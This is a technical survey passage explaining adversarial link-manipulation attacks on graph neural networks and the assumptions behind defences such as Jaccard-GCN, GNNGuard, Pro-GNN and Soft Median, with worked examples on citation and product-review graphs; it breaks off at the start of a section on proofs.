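# Assumptions behind robust graph neural network defences against adversarial attacks

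## Graph neural networks and how they are attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consists of items and the links between them. To predict something about an item, the model combines the item's own data with the data of the items linked to it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, from drug discovery and traffic forecasting to fraud detection. Because the predictions depend on links, an attacker who adds or removes a few of them can change the prediction for an item without touching the item's own data. Since 2018, researchers have published many such attacks, along with defences meant to stop them. Each defence works only if certain assumptions about the data and the attacker hold.

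### Classifying the nodes of a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of links, often called edges, between pairs of nodes. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) builds one from Amazon reviews. Each node is a product, and two products are linked if the same person reviewed both. Each node has features, which here record the words in the product's reviews, and a label, here the product's category. Node classification is the task of using the known labels to work out the missing ones. Links help with this. If a garden hose's reviews talk mostly about late delivery, its category is hard to tell from the words alone, but it is fairly obvious if the same people also reviewed rakes and plant pots.

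A graph with n nodes has an adjacency matrix A, an n-by-n table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and a feature matrix X with one row per node. Labels are usually scarce. The experiments in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which made the graph convolutional network (GCN) the standard GNN, used only 20 labelled nodes per class for training.

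They did, however, give the model the features and links of every node during training, including the test nodes, whose labels were withheld. This is called transductive learning. In inductive learning, the test nodes appear only after training, as when a shop lists a new product and uses an existing model to predict its category.

### Message passing

A GCN is a stack of layers, and each layer applies the same rule:

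$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix H⁽ˡ⁾ holds one row of numbers for each node after l layers, and H⁽⁰⁾ is X. The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ contains the weights that the model learns in training. Ã is the adjacency matrix plus a link from every node to itself, so that each node's own data is included, and D̃ is a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each node has in Ã. Multiplying by these matrices replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, where neighbour j counts towards node i with weight 1/√(d̃ᵢd̃ⱼ). A neighbour with few links therefore counts more than one with many. σ is a non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. This scheme is called message passing because each node in effect receives its neighbours' numbers at every layer. Kipf and Welling's standard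 model has two layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two links away, and a last step turns the output into a probability for each class.

A simplified example with one layer shows how an attack works. The layer takes a plain mean instead of a weighted sum, and a positive score means "garden" while a negative one means "pet supplies". A node and its two neighbours each score 1, so the mean is 1 and the node is classified as a garden product. An attacker then links the node to two products that each score −3, without changing its features or original links. The mean becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/5 = −0.6, which changes the node's class to pet supplies.

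Deleting links would have achieved nothing here, because the node still scores 1 with both neighbours gone. Insertion is stronger because the attacker can search the whole graph for the most misleading partners, while deletion can only remove existing links. A node with more neighbours is also harder to flip. If this one had twenty, all scoring 1, the two hostile links would lower the mean only to about 0.65, and the attacker would need eight to flip it.

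Averaging over neighbours helps when neighbours resemble each other. The tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily, and the tendency to differ is called heterophily. Kipf and Welling noted that older graph methods explicitly assume homophily, and that this assumption can be too restrictive because linked nodes need not be similar. Their own model has no term for homophily in its training objective, but it still makes each node's representation more like those of its neighbours. Bahi's survey finds that heterophily makes models of this kind perform worse in almost every field where they are applied.

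### What the attacker can do

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. For graphs it has five main axes.

Attacks differ in when they change the graph. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from corrupted data, while an evasion attack changes it after training. In transductive learning the test nodes are part of the training data, so Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that evasion is unrealistic there and that a fair test has to retrain the model on the manipulated graph. Evasion fits inductive learning better.

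Attackers can also work by modification, which changes the links or features of existing nodes, or by injection, which adds new nodes with their own links and features. In the product graph, writing fake reviews of existing products is modification, and listing fake products with invented reviews is injection. Treating links and features separately can be artificial, because a fake review both adds words to a product's features and links that product to everything else the same account has reviewed. An account that reviews ten otherwise unconnected products creates 45 links between them.

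A global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph, while a targeted (or local) attack aims to change the prediction for one node. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which manipulate the target itself, and influencer attacks, which manipulate only other nodes, such as hijacked accounts in the target's neighbourhood. The second layer of a GCN makes influencer attacks possible, because a change to a neighbour's links reaches the target through the neighbour.

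Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model and its learned weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little beyond inputs and outputs. In the grey-box setting, which lies between the two, the attacker has the data and the training labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute, called a surrogate, to plan the attack on. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) chose the grey-box setting for their large comparison in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, arguing that white-box access is often unrealistic. White-box tests, however, come closest to measuring the worst case, which is useful for a defender to know even if no real attacker could achieve it.

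The last axis is the budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. Researchers usually state it as a percentage of the graph's links for global attacks, and relative to the target's degree (its number of links) for targeted attacks. They disagree about what size is reasonable. Some attacks must also be inconspicuous. Zügner and colleagues allowed the attacker to change links only if a statistical test could hardly distinguish the resulting degree distribution from the original. They allowed the attacker to add a word to a node's features only if it plausibly goes with words the node already has.

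### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, give both kinds of attack in a common form. Write f for the model, θ for its weights, y for the labels, and Ã (from here on) for the attacked adjacency matrix. Evasion is the problem

$$\max_{\tilde A}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta,\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A,X),\,y\big)$$

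The attacker looks for the graph on which the trained model does worst, as measured by a loss ℓ_attack. The expression ‖Ã − A‖₀ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ, and Δ is the budget. The factor of 2 is needed because each undirected link fills two entries. The weights θ* come from training on the clean graph A and stay fixed.

Poisoning changes one symbol, since training now takes place on the attacked graph:

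$$\max_{\tilde A}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta,\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde A,X),\,y\big)$$

This is much harder to solve because every candidate graph yields different weights, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model to evaluate each one. A problem like this, with one optimisation nested in another, is called bilevel.

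Exhaustive search is infeasible for both problems. A graph of 2,708 nodes has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes whose link an attacker could flip (add if absent, remove if present), and there are some 6.7 trillion ways to choose two flips. Practical attacks are therefore approximations. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed where another failed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against a worst-case attacker.

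### Four attack algorithms

Researchers have tested most defences on a handful of algorithms, which differ mainly in how they pick links.

Nettack, a 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, targets one node at a time. It first trains a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step. For every permitted flip of a link or feature, it then computes how much the flip would raise the score of the best wrong class relative to that of the current class. It makes the best flip, recomputes, and repeats until the budget runs out. On a citation graph, with a budget of the target's degree plus two, direct attacks reduced the share of target nodes that a GCN retrained after the attack classified correctly from 90% to 1%. Influencer attacks through five neighbours left 67% correct. Direct attacks still did serious damage when the attacker could observe only the tenth of the graph nearest the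 target.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack that addresses the bilevel problem directly. Metattack trains a surrogate model for 100 steps, then differentiates back through the whole training run to estimate how a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix would affect the loss after training. It flips the link with the largest estimated effect and repeats the process. Because the attacker lacks the test nodes' labels, the algorithm uses a model's predictions in their place. Changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error rate on one citation graph from 16.6% to 24.5%. On another, the attack left the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores links.

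Zügner and Günnemann also found that about 81% of Metattack's changes were insertions, and 71% of all changes were new links between nodes of different classes. Many defences build on this pattern, but it explains only part of the damage. A baseline that used all the true labels to randomly add links between classes and remove links within them raised the error only to 18.0%. Most of the harm was in the learned weights. A model trained on the clean graph kept 83% accuracy when applied to a graph with a quarter of its links altered. One trained on the altered graph reached only 52% even when applied to the clean graph, so cleaning the graph after training would not have fixed the problem.

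Projected gradient descent (PGD) considers all links together instead of picking them one by one. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) replaced each yes-or-no decision to flip a link with a probability of flipping it, so that the attack can adjust all the probabilities at once by following the gradient of its loss. After each step it projects them back onto the budget by subtracting the same amount from each if their sum is too large, and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. At the end it draws 20 random graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget. With 5% of links changed after training, a GCN's error on the Cora citation graph rose from 18.2% to 28.0%, against 22.7% for Metattack. The comparison favours PGD, since Metattack is designed for a model that retrains. Xu and colleagues also proposed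 a version for retraining models, but Mujkanovic and colleagues later reported that it does worse than training the model on the graph from an evasion attack. Their own attack, which runs PGD on Metattack's gradients, was often stronger than Metattack.

PGD has to store a number for every pair of nodes, which is impossible on a large graph. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduces projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on one random block of candidate links at a time. The attack takes a PGD step on the block, keeps the promising candidates, replaces the others with a new random draw, and repeats. Memory use then depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues also changed the attack's loss, because the usual one (cross-entropy) uses much of the budget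 on nodes the model already misclassifies. They designed PR-BCD for evasion, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapts it to poisoning.

On small graphs, the choice of attack algorithm may matter less than the original papers suggest. Ngo and colleagues re-ran seven attacks under one protocol and included targets with many links, which the usual selection method tends to miss. When attacks could change only one link, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets on Cora in evasion and 33.5% in poisoning. PR-BCD, computed on a surrogate model, reached 32.1% and 32.8%. A crude baseline that picks nodes by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate, reached 13.2% and 15.5%.

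### The standard test graphs

Three citation graphs recur throughout this literature. Their nodes are scientific papers, their links are citations, their features record which words a paper uses, and their labels are subject areas. Kipf and Welling list these sizes:

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Classes | Features per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
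| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |

These graphs have variants, and papers do not always distinguish them by name. Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes. All of the graphs are sparse. An average Cora paper has four links and an average Citeseer paper has fewer than three, so the two-neighbour node in the worked example is close to typical. A 5% budget on Cora allows an attacker to change about 271 links.

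Most studies use small graphs because of memory limits. Ngo and colleagues observe that most early attack papers used graphs with fewer than 5,000 nodes. An attack that keeps the full adjacency matrix needs memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that the matrix alone takes 1.56 gigabytes for Pubmed, and an attack based on it around 20. For a graph of 169,000 papers the matrix takes 115 gigabytes, and for a shopping graph of 2.4 million products it takes 24 terabytes. Defences can also need too much memory or time. When In and colleagues compared their method with twelve others on Pubmed, two ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card and a third failed to finish within a day.

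Results on the three small citation graphs may not carry over to other graphs. On the graph of 2.4 million products, Geisler and colleagues pushed a GNN's accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores links, by changing only about 2% of the links. They found undefended models much more fragile on the largest graphs than on the small ones, so experiments on Cora may well understate the danger elsewhere. The three citation graphs are also homophilous, which suits any defence that treats links between unlike nodes as suspicious. The attacks on them are artificial, generated by algorithms like the four above rather than by anyone with something to gain.

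Defences against these attacks rely on five assumptions, though few rely on all of them. The first is that the node features are clean, so a defence can use them to judge whether links are genuine. The second is that the graph is homophilous, so a link between dissimilar nodes is probably false. The third is that the attacker's budget is limited, so most of the graph is still genuine. The fourth is that a clean reference graph is available, either from an outside source or from a trusted part of the attacked graph. The fifth is that the attacker does not know about the defence and so does not design the attack to evade it.

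## How the main defences work and what each assumes

Some defences repair the graph, others change how the model combines information from a node's neighbours, and others change how the model trains. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into these groups and noticed that many were designed in the same way. Researchers look for a property that separates fake links from genuine ones, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and then build a filter that uses it. Most of the well-known defences date from 2019 to 2024, and many were designed this way, so they work only against attacks that behave like those in the original study.

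### Feature similarity

One of the simplest filters deletes suspicious links before training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* after studying what attacks on GCNs change. They found that changing links did more damage than changing features, that attacks usually added links rather than removing them, and that the new links tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. When they ran Nettack on a Cora-ML paper with three links, the attack removed a link to a similar paper and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

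Their first defence let the GCN learn a weight for each link. On one attacked paper, an ordinary GCN gave the wrong class with 99.8% confidence, while the GCN with learnable weights gave the right class with 91.2% confidence. It had learned low weights for most of the links between dissimilar papers. Learning a weight for every link adds parameters, which could hurt accuracy and make large graphs harder to handle, so Wu and colleagues replaced the weights with a fixed rule. Other researchers call the result Jaccard-GCN. It scores each linked pair of nodes with the Jaccard index:

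$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}}$$

Here M₁₁ is the number of features that both nodes have, while M₁₀ and M₀₁ count those that only one of them has. For two word lists, the score is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The defence deletes every link whose score is zero, or below some low threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

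Suppose the reviews of a garden hose contain the words "garden", "water", "leak" and "tap". Links from the hose to four other products would fare as follows:

| Other product | Words in its reviews | Jaccard score | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rake | garden, leaves, handle, sturdy | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | Kept |
| Dog lead | dog, walk, strong, clip | 0/8 = 0 | Cut |
| Dog shower | dog, water, leak, tap | 3/5 = 0.60 | Kept |
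| Dog lead with one word added | dog, walk, strong, clip, garden | 1/8 ≈ 0.13 | Kept |

An attacker who wants the model to classify the hose as a pet product gains nothing by linking it to the dog lead. The dog shower is a better choice, because it is a pet product but resembles the hose more than the rake does. Adding one word to the dog lead's features also gets the link past the filter. In a review graph this edit takes almost no extra effort, because the fake review that helps create the link can include the word "garden". A higher threshold would remove the link to the edited dog lead but would also remove genuine links. The genuine link that Nettack removed in Wu and colleagues' example scored only 0.113.

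Jaccard-GCN assumes that attackers connect their targets to nodes with no features in common, and that nobody has tampered with the features. Both assumptions held in the original tests. Wu and colleagues ran Nettack and three gradient-based attacks against 40 target nodes on each of two citation graphs. The GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly without the defence, but 60% to 78% on Cora-ML and 78% to 83% on Citeseer with it. Accuracy on clean graphs barely changed. They concluded that the defence's effectiveness does not depend on the attack. But none of the four attacks was designed to avoid linking nodes with no features in common, so the experiment shows only that all four tended to add such links.

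Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the filter inside the model. At every layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of each pair of linked nodes and turns it into a weight. A node with N neighbours of non-zero similarity gives itself a weight of 1/(N + 1) and divides the rest among the neighbours in proportion to their similarity. If three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the node keeps a weight of 0.25 and gives them about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.04. A small learned function then scores each link from its weights in the two directions, and GNNGuard drops the link at that layer if the score is too low. The last step blends the result with the weight from the layer before:

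$$\omega^{(k)}_{uv}=\beta\,\omega^{(k-1)}_{uv}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^{(k)}_{uv}$$

Here α̂ is the weight after pruning, and β is a learned number between 0 and 1. The blending keeps training stable when many links disappear at once.

Under direct Nettack attacks on Cora, an undefended GCN classified 25% of the targets correctly, Jaccard-GCN 52.5% and GNNGuard 70.5%. The gains were smaller on a larger citation graph and a graph of interacting proteins, where GNNGuard raised accuracy from 23.5% and 21.5%, respectively, to about 43% on both. GNNGuard is still a common baseline. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues found that one-link Nettack evasion attacks on Cora succeeded on 6.8% of targets against GNNGuard and 29.6% against an undefended GCN. Those attacks were computed on a surrogate model and did not take the defence into account.

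GNNGuard assumes that genuine neighbours resemble the target node more than fake ones do. It weights links by degree of similarity, so fake neighbours can have something in common with the target, but one that closely resembles it would still get a large weight. From the second layer on, node representations already include information from neighbours, so a fake link that survives the first layer makes the two nodes it connects look more alike.

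Zhang and Zitnik also built a version of GNNGuard for heterophilic graphs, which compares nodes by their structural role. It describes each node by 73 counts of small patterns in the surrounding links, such as triangles and stars. On synthetic graphs where the role determined the label, Nettack cut the accuracy of one type of GNN from 89.1% to 45.0%, and this version restored it to 77.5%. It does not need linked nodes to have similar features, but the defender must know in advance which kind of similarity to look for. The counts also depend on the links, which the attacker changes.

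### Low rank

A different filter ignores the meaning of the features and looks at the adjacency matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

$$A=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

Each singular value σᵢ measures how much its pattern contributes, and the rank is the number of patterns with a non-zero value. If a graph has two separate groups, and every node links to itself and to every other node in its group, the matrix has rank two however large the groups are. Real graphs are less regular, but a few patterns often capture their main communities. Keeping only the first r terms gives the closest matrix of rank r.

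*All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) compared the singular values of graphs before and after Nettack and found that the attack mainly changed the small ones. The paper's defence, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency and feature matrices with rank-10 approximations and trains a GCN on those.

Entezari and colleagues also argued that this should work against direct attacks. A direct attack changes links at a single node, so the changes form a star. A star of n changes has a largest singular value of √n, and Nettack's usual budget for a target of degree d is n = d + 2. If √(d + 2) is smaller than the graph's tenth singular value, the approximation should discard the attack. They estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes in their three test graphs have too many links for this to hold. The argument is only approximate, because adding two matrices mixes their patterns,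 and it doesn't cover attacks that spread their changes over many nodes.

SVD-GCN approximates the graph by its largest patterns. It assumes that an attack leaves these patterns nearly intact and that they contain enough of the graph to classify its nodes. On Citeseer, Nettack cut the share of targeted nodes that a GCN classified correctly from 83% to 2%, and the defence raised it to 64%. The second assumption held less well on Cora-ML, where the approximation lowered accuracy by six percentage points even without an attack.

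Entezari and colleagues then tested the first half by building LowBlow, an attack designed to violate it. LowBlow takes Nettack's changes and replaces their strongest patterns with those of the graph itself. SVD-GCN classified only 31% to 38% of LowBlow's targets correctly, but the attack visibly altered the degree distribution. When they restricted LowBlow to changes that preserved the distribution, it again affected mainly the small singular values. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank and that the defence therefore stops them. One attack and one definition of "unnoticeable" are weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

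The defence did much worse against a global attack. When Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) used Metattack to change 25% of Cora's links in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, SVD-GCN reached 52.1% accuracy, against 47.5% for an undefended GCN. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) still relies on the low-rank premise, observing that both Nettack and Metattack raise the rank and leave the largest patterns unchanged. It also aims to reduce the heavy computation that dense matrices require.

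### Learning a new graph

Jin and colleagues thought that one round of cleaning before training was too crude for a complex attack. Their own defence, Pro-GNN, learns a new adjacency matrix S together with the weights of the GNN. Their starting point was a study of Metattack, which raised the rank of the matrix and tended to link nodes with very different features. Removing the fake links also lowered the rank faster than removing genuine ones. Pro-GNN turns these observations into a single objective, in which Ã is the attacked matrix:

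$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \|\tilde A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^{T}\hat L X\big)$$

The first term is the sum of squared differences between the new graph and the attacked one. It keeps the two close, which makes sense only if most of the attacked graph is genuine. The second adds up the entries of S and so favours graphs with few links. The third, the nuclear norm, adds up the singular values and favours low rank. The fourth is the usual training loss, which steers the new graph towards one that helps classification. The last term measures how much features differ across links, with L̂ a matrix computed from S. Written out, it is

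$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

where xᵢ is the feature list of node i and dᵢ is its degree in the new graph. A strong link between two nodes with very different features is therefore expensive. The numbers α, β, γ and λ set the importance of each term.

In each round of training, Pro-GNN takes a gradient step on S, shrinks all its singular values by one fixed amount and then all its entries by another, and clips the entries to between 0 and 1. It then updates the GNN's weights on the new graph.

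Each term adds a premise: the attacker changed few links, the clean graph is sparse and low-rank, and linked nodes have similar features. Jin and colleagues also state outright that the features are unperturbed. One of their experiments indicates how much depends on that. They let Metattack change 25% of the links and compared Pro-GNN with a GCN that used the attacked graph and with one that ignored all links:

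| Graph | GCN | GCN without links | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer | 56.9% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 75.5% | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| Polblogs (no features) | 49.2% | 51.8% | 63.2% |

Under heavy attack on Cora, Pro-GNN gained 22 points over the GCN, but deleting every link would have gained 15. Without its feature term, Pro-GNN reached only 56.5% accuracy, worse than using no graph at all, so much of the protection came from clean features. With only 5% of the links changed, the feature term made almost no difference. The other terms can still help when a graph has no features, as they did on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, although accuracy there was above 93% without an attack.

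If clean features matter this much, a defence could build the whole graph from them. *SLAPS* (Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi, 2021) does this, though its purpose is to use GNNs on data that comes without a graph. It passes each node's features through a small neural network and links the node to the k nodes whose outputs are most similar. A GCN then classifies the nodes on this new graph, and the classification loss trains both networks.

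That loss alone gives too little guidance, because in a two-layer GCN a link affects the loss only if it is close enough to a labelled node. Fatemi and colleagues calculated that 48.8% of the links in the original Cora graph and 91.6% of those in Pubmed are too far away. SLAPS therefore adds a second task, which corrupts some of the features and trains another GNN to restore them using the same learned graph, so that links far from any label also affect training.

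The second task relies on the hypothesis, stated by Fatemi and colleagues, that a graph that is good for predicting features is also good for predicting labels. Attacks on links cannot harm a model that doesn't use them, but corrupted features would damage both the graph and the classifier. SLAPS also loses any useful information the genuine links could have added. Its original experiments included no adversarial attacks. In the closest test, Fatemi and colleagues replaced some of the links with random ones and used the noisy graph as a starting point. SLAPS removed 76% of the random links on Cora when they made up a quarter of the graph.

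RSGNN keeps the observed links but uses features to decide how far to trust them. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels*, trained a link predictor that sees only the features of two nodes, because a GNN would spread the effect of fake links. The predictor learns from the attacked graph, so some of its examples are wrong. To limit the harm, each existing link between nodes i and j contributes

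$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\tau^2}\right)(w_{ij}-1)^2$$

to the loss, where wᵢⱼ is the predicted strength of the link and τ is a constant. Links between similar nodes push the prediction towards 1, while links between dissimilar nodes hardly count. For pairs without a link the weighting is reversed, and the most dissimilar pairs push hardest towards 0. RSGNN then drops links with a low predicted strength and adds new ones between similar nodes.

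In its original tests on Cora, with 1% of nodes labelled and 15% of links changed by Metattack, RSGNN reached 70.8% accuracy, against 41.7% for Pro-GNN and 26.8% for a GCN. Some of its lead over the GCN comes from adding links, which helps when labels are scarce, rather than from robustness. RSGNN was already ten points ahead on the clean graph. The method assumes that fake links are a small minority and that the features are clean. Dai and colleagues tested it only against changes to links.

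Three other methods are meant to depend less on features because they also use the graph's structure. If many of the same products link to both a hose and a rake, the two probably belong together even if someone has filled their reviews with nonsense. According to In and colleagues, GEN uses Bayesian inference to estimate a new graph from the features and from connections beyond immediate neighbours. CoGSL also learns a graph from features and structure. STABLE first finds links that are easy to recognise as fake and creates several versions of the graph by randomly removing some of these links. It then trains node representations to agree across the versions and uses those representations to refine the graph.

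GEN, CoGSL and STABLE all need enough of the graph's structure to be genuine. According to In and colleagues, GEN and CoGSL become much less accurate as Metattack's budget grows from 5% to 25% of the links. They also point out that many of the links STABLE removes are genuine, so it loses useful information.

### Transfer from clean graphs

The defences described so far have to infer which links are fake, whereas PA-GNN learns from examples where the fake links are known. Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks*. The method attacks clean graphs by adding links, then trains a GNN to give those links low attention scores, which are the weights a node gives to its neighbours' information. It then adapts this model to the attacked graph. The training procedure, called meta-optimisation, looks for initial model weights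 that need only a little adjustment to work on a new graph.

The clean graphs come from domains similar to that of the attacked graph. To protect a shop's review graph, for instance, the defender might use review graphs from other shops. Zhang and Zitnik saw the need for several such graphs as a practical limitation. In and colleagues called it unrealistic to assume that clean graphs are available, because real graphs contain noise of their own.

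Even when a suitable clean graph exists, the defence still needs the fake links in the attacked graph to resemble the ones it was trained on. If the training attack joins dissimilar nodes and the real attacker joins similar ones, the model learns to recognise the wrong kind of link, even though the outside graph was clean. SG-GSR, In and colleagues' own method, uses no outside graphs and instead looks for a clean part of the attacked graph.

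### Robust aggregation

Another family of defences changes how each node combines its neighbours' values, without changing the links. A GCN takes a weighted mean, which an attacker can move as far as they like with a single extreme value. These defences replace the mean with a statistic such as the median, which is much harder to move.

In the earlier example of the garden product, the attack left the node with the values 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3. Their mean is −0.6, but their median is still 1, and would be even if the hostile neighbours' values were −3,000. A third hostile neighbour would make three values of each kind, so the median, usually taken as the average of the two middle values, would be −1. A fourth would bring it to −3.

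An ordinary median is awkward to train with, so Geisler and colleagues proposed a smooth version, the Soft Median, in the same 2021 paper as the PR-BCD attack. It finds the median of each feature across the neighbourhood, measures each neighbour's distance from it, and takes a weighted mean in which the weights fall exponentially with distance. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the weights fall more slowly. At a temperature of 1, the two hostile neighbours in the example each get about 2% of the weight of a genuine one, and the result is 0.95. At a temperature of 4, the result is 0.21, and at very high temperatures the Soft Median approaches an ordinary mean.

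The Soft Median assumes that hostile nodes make up less than half of each neighbourhood. It does not assume that the attacker chooses dissimilar nodes, because similar ones would do little damage at that layer. The limit is easy to exceed for nodes with few links. A node with d genuine neighbours has d + 1 genuine values, including its own, while Nettack's usual budget allows d + 2 insertions, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on insertions always gains a majority. Genuine neighbours must also mostly agree with each other, since a minority has little influence on a median even when it is genuine.

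Hostile values can shift a median even when they make up less than half of the total. If the genuine values are 0, 1 and 2, two hostile values of −3 shift the median from 1 to 0. RUNG, a 2024 design, aims to remove this bias. It estimates each node's representation by penalising its distance from those of its neighbours, but the penalty stops growing beyond a certain distance, so a neighbour far enough away has no influence. In the example, a suitable cut-off would leave only 0, 1 and 2, and the estimate would return to 1. This brings back a form of the similarity premise, because hostile neighbours must lie beyond the cut-off for RUNG to exclude them, and an attacker can look for nodes just inside it.

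### Training methods

Training methods keep the graph and try to make the model depend less on any one part of it. GRAND creates many copies of the data, sets randomly chosen features to zero in each, and mixes every node's features with those of nodes one, two or more links away. One small neural network classifies the nodes in all the copies, and the training loss penalises differences between copies in its predictions for the same node. The network learns to classify nodes from incomplete information about their neighbourhoods.

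GRAND assumes that a model robust to randomly missing features will also be robust to deliberately chosen fake links. This may not hold, because random gaps tend to cancel out across a neighbourhood, whereas an attacker picks links whose effects add up. GRAND also uses the attacked links when it mixes the features, so the fake neighbours remain in every copy.

Adversarial training tackles this problem by practising against attacks. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, describes it as a loop with two steps. The first finds changes that maximise the model's loss, and the second updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed data. For attacks on links, the objective is

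$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|A'-A\|_0\le 2\Delta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X),\,y\big)$$

In adversarial training, the inner problem is an evasion attack that targets the labelled nodes, and the outer problem is ordinary training. The defender can also train against perturbed features in this way. Xu and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs and used it to solve the inner problem.

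No algorithm solves the inner problem exactly, so the model is trained on approximate attacks. This protects it only if these attacks are at least as harmful as those it later faces and the defender has guessed the budget Δ correctly. The defender also needs a clean graph A to start from, which may not be available after a poisoning attack. In transductive learning, a defender who does have a clean graph could simply memorise it.

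The table compares the main designs by what they do, what they need and how researchers first tested them.

| Defence | Mechanism | Premise | Attacks in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between nodes with no shared features | Fake links join nodes with nothing in common, and features are clean | Nettack and three gradient-based attacks |
| GNNGuard | Weights and prunes links by similarity at each layer | Genuine neighbours are more alike than fake ones | Nettack (direct and influencer), Metattack |
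| SVD-GCN | Keeps the ten largest singular components | Attacks leave these components intact, and they suffice for classification | Nettack, LowBlow |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a sparse, low-rank graph with similar neighbours | Most links are genuine, and features are clean | Metattack, Nettack, random links |
| SLAPS | Builds a new graph from features | A graph that predicts features also predicts labels | None (random link noise only) |
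| RSGNN | Predicts link strength from features | Fake links are few, and features are clean | Metattack, Nettack, random changes |
| PA-GNN | Learns to spot fake links on other graphs | Clean graphs from a similar domain exist, and fake links look alike across graphs | Poisoning attacks |
| Soft Median | Gives less weight to neighbours far from the median | Hostile nodes are a minority in each neighbourhood | Evasion and poisoning attacks on links |
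| GRAND | Trains for consistent predictions when features are missing | Coping with random gaps carries over to chosen attacks | Poisoning attacks on links |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked versions of a clean graph | Practice attacks are as harmful as real ones | PGD, in Xu and colleagues' version |

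## Proofs about clean reference graphs and attack budgets

In transductive learning, the clean graph used for adversarial training already contains the test nodes, so the defender has seen the clean version of everything an evasion attacker will later change. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) proved in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that perfect robustness is then trivial to achieve, which casts doubt on earlier experiments that measured robustness in this setting. They also argued that the usual attack budgets let the attacker change too much.

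### Storing the clean graph

Let G be the clean graph, with its links and features, and let B(G) be the set of graphs that the attacker can turn it into within the budget. A model f with weights θ makes the following number of mistakes on the test nodes, first without an attack and then under the worst possible one:

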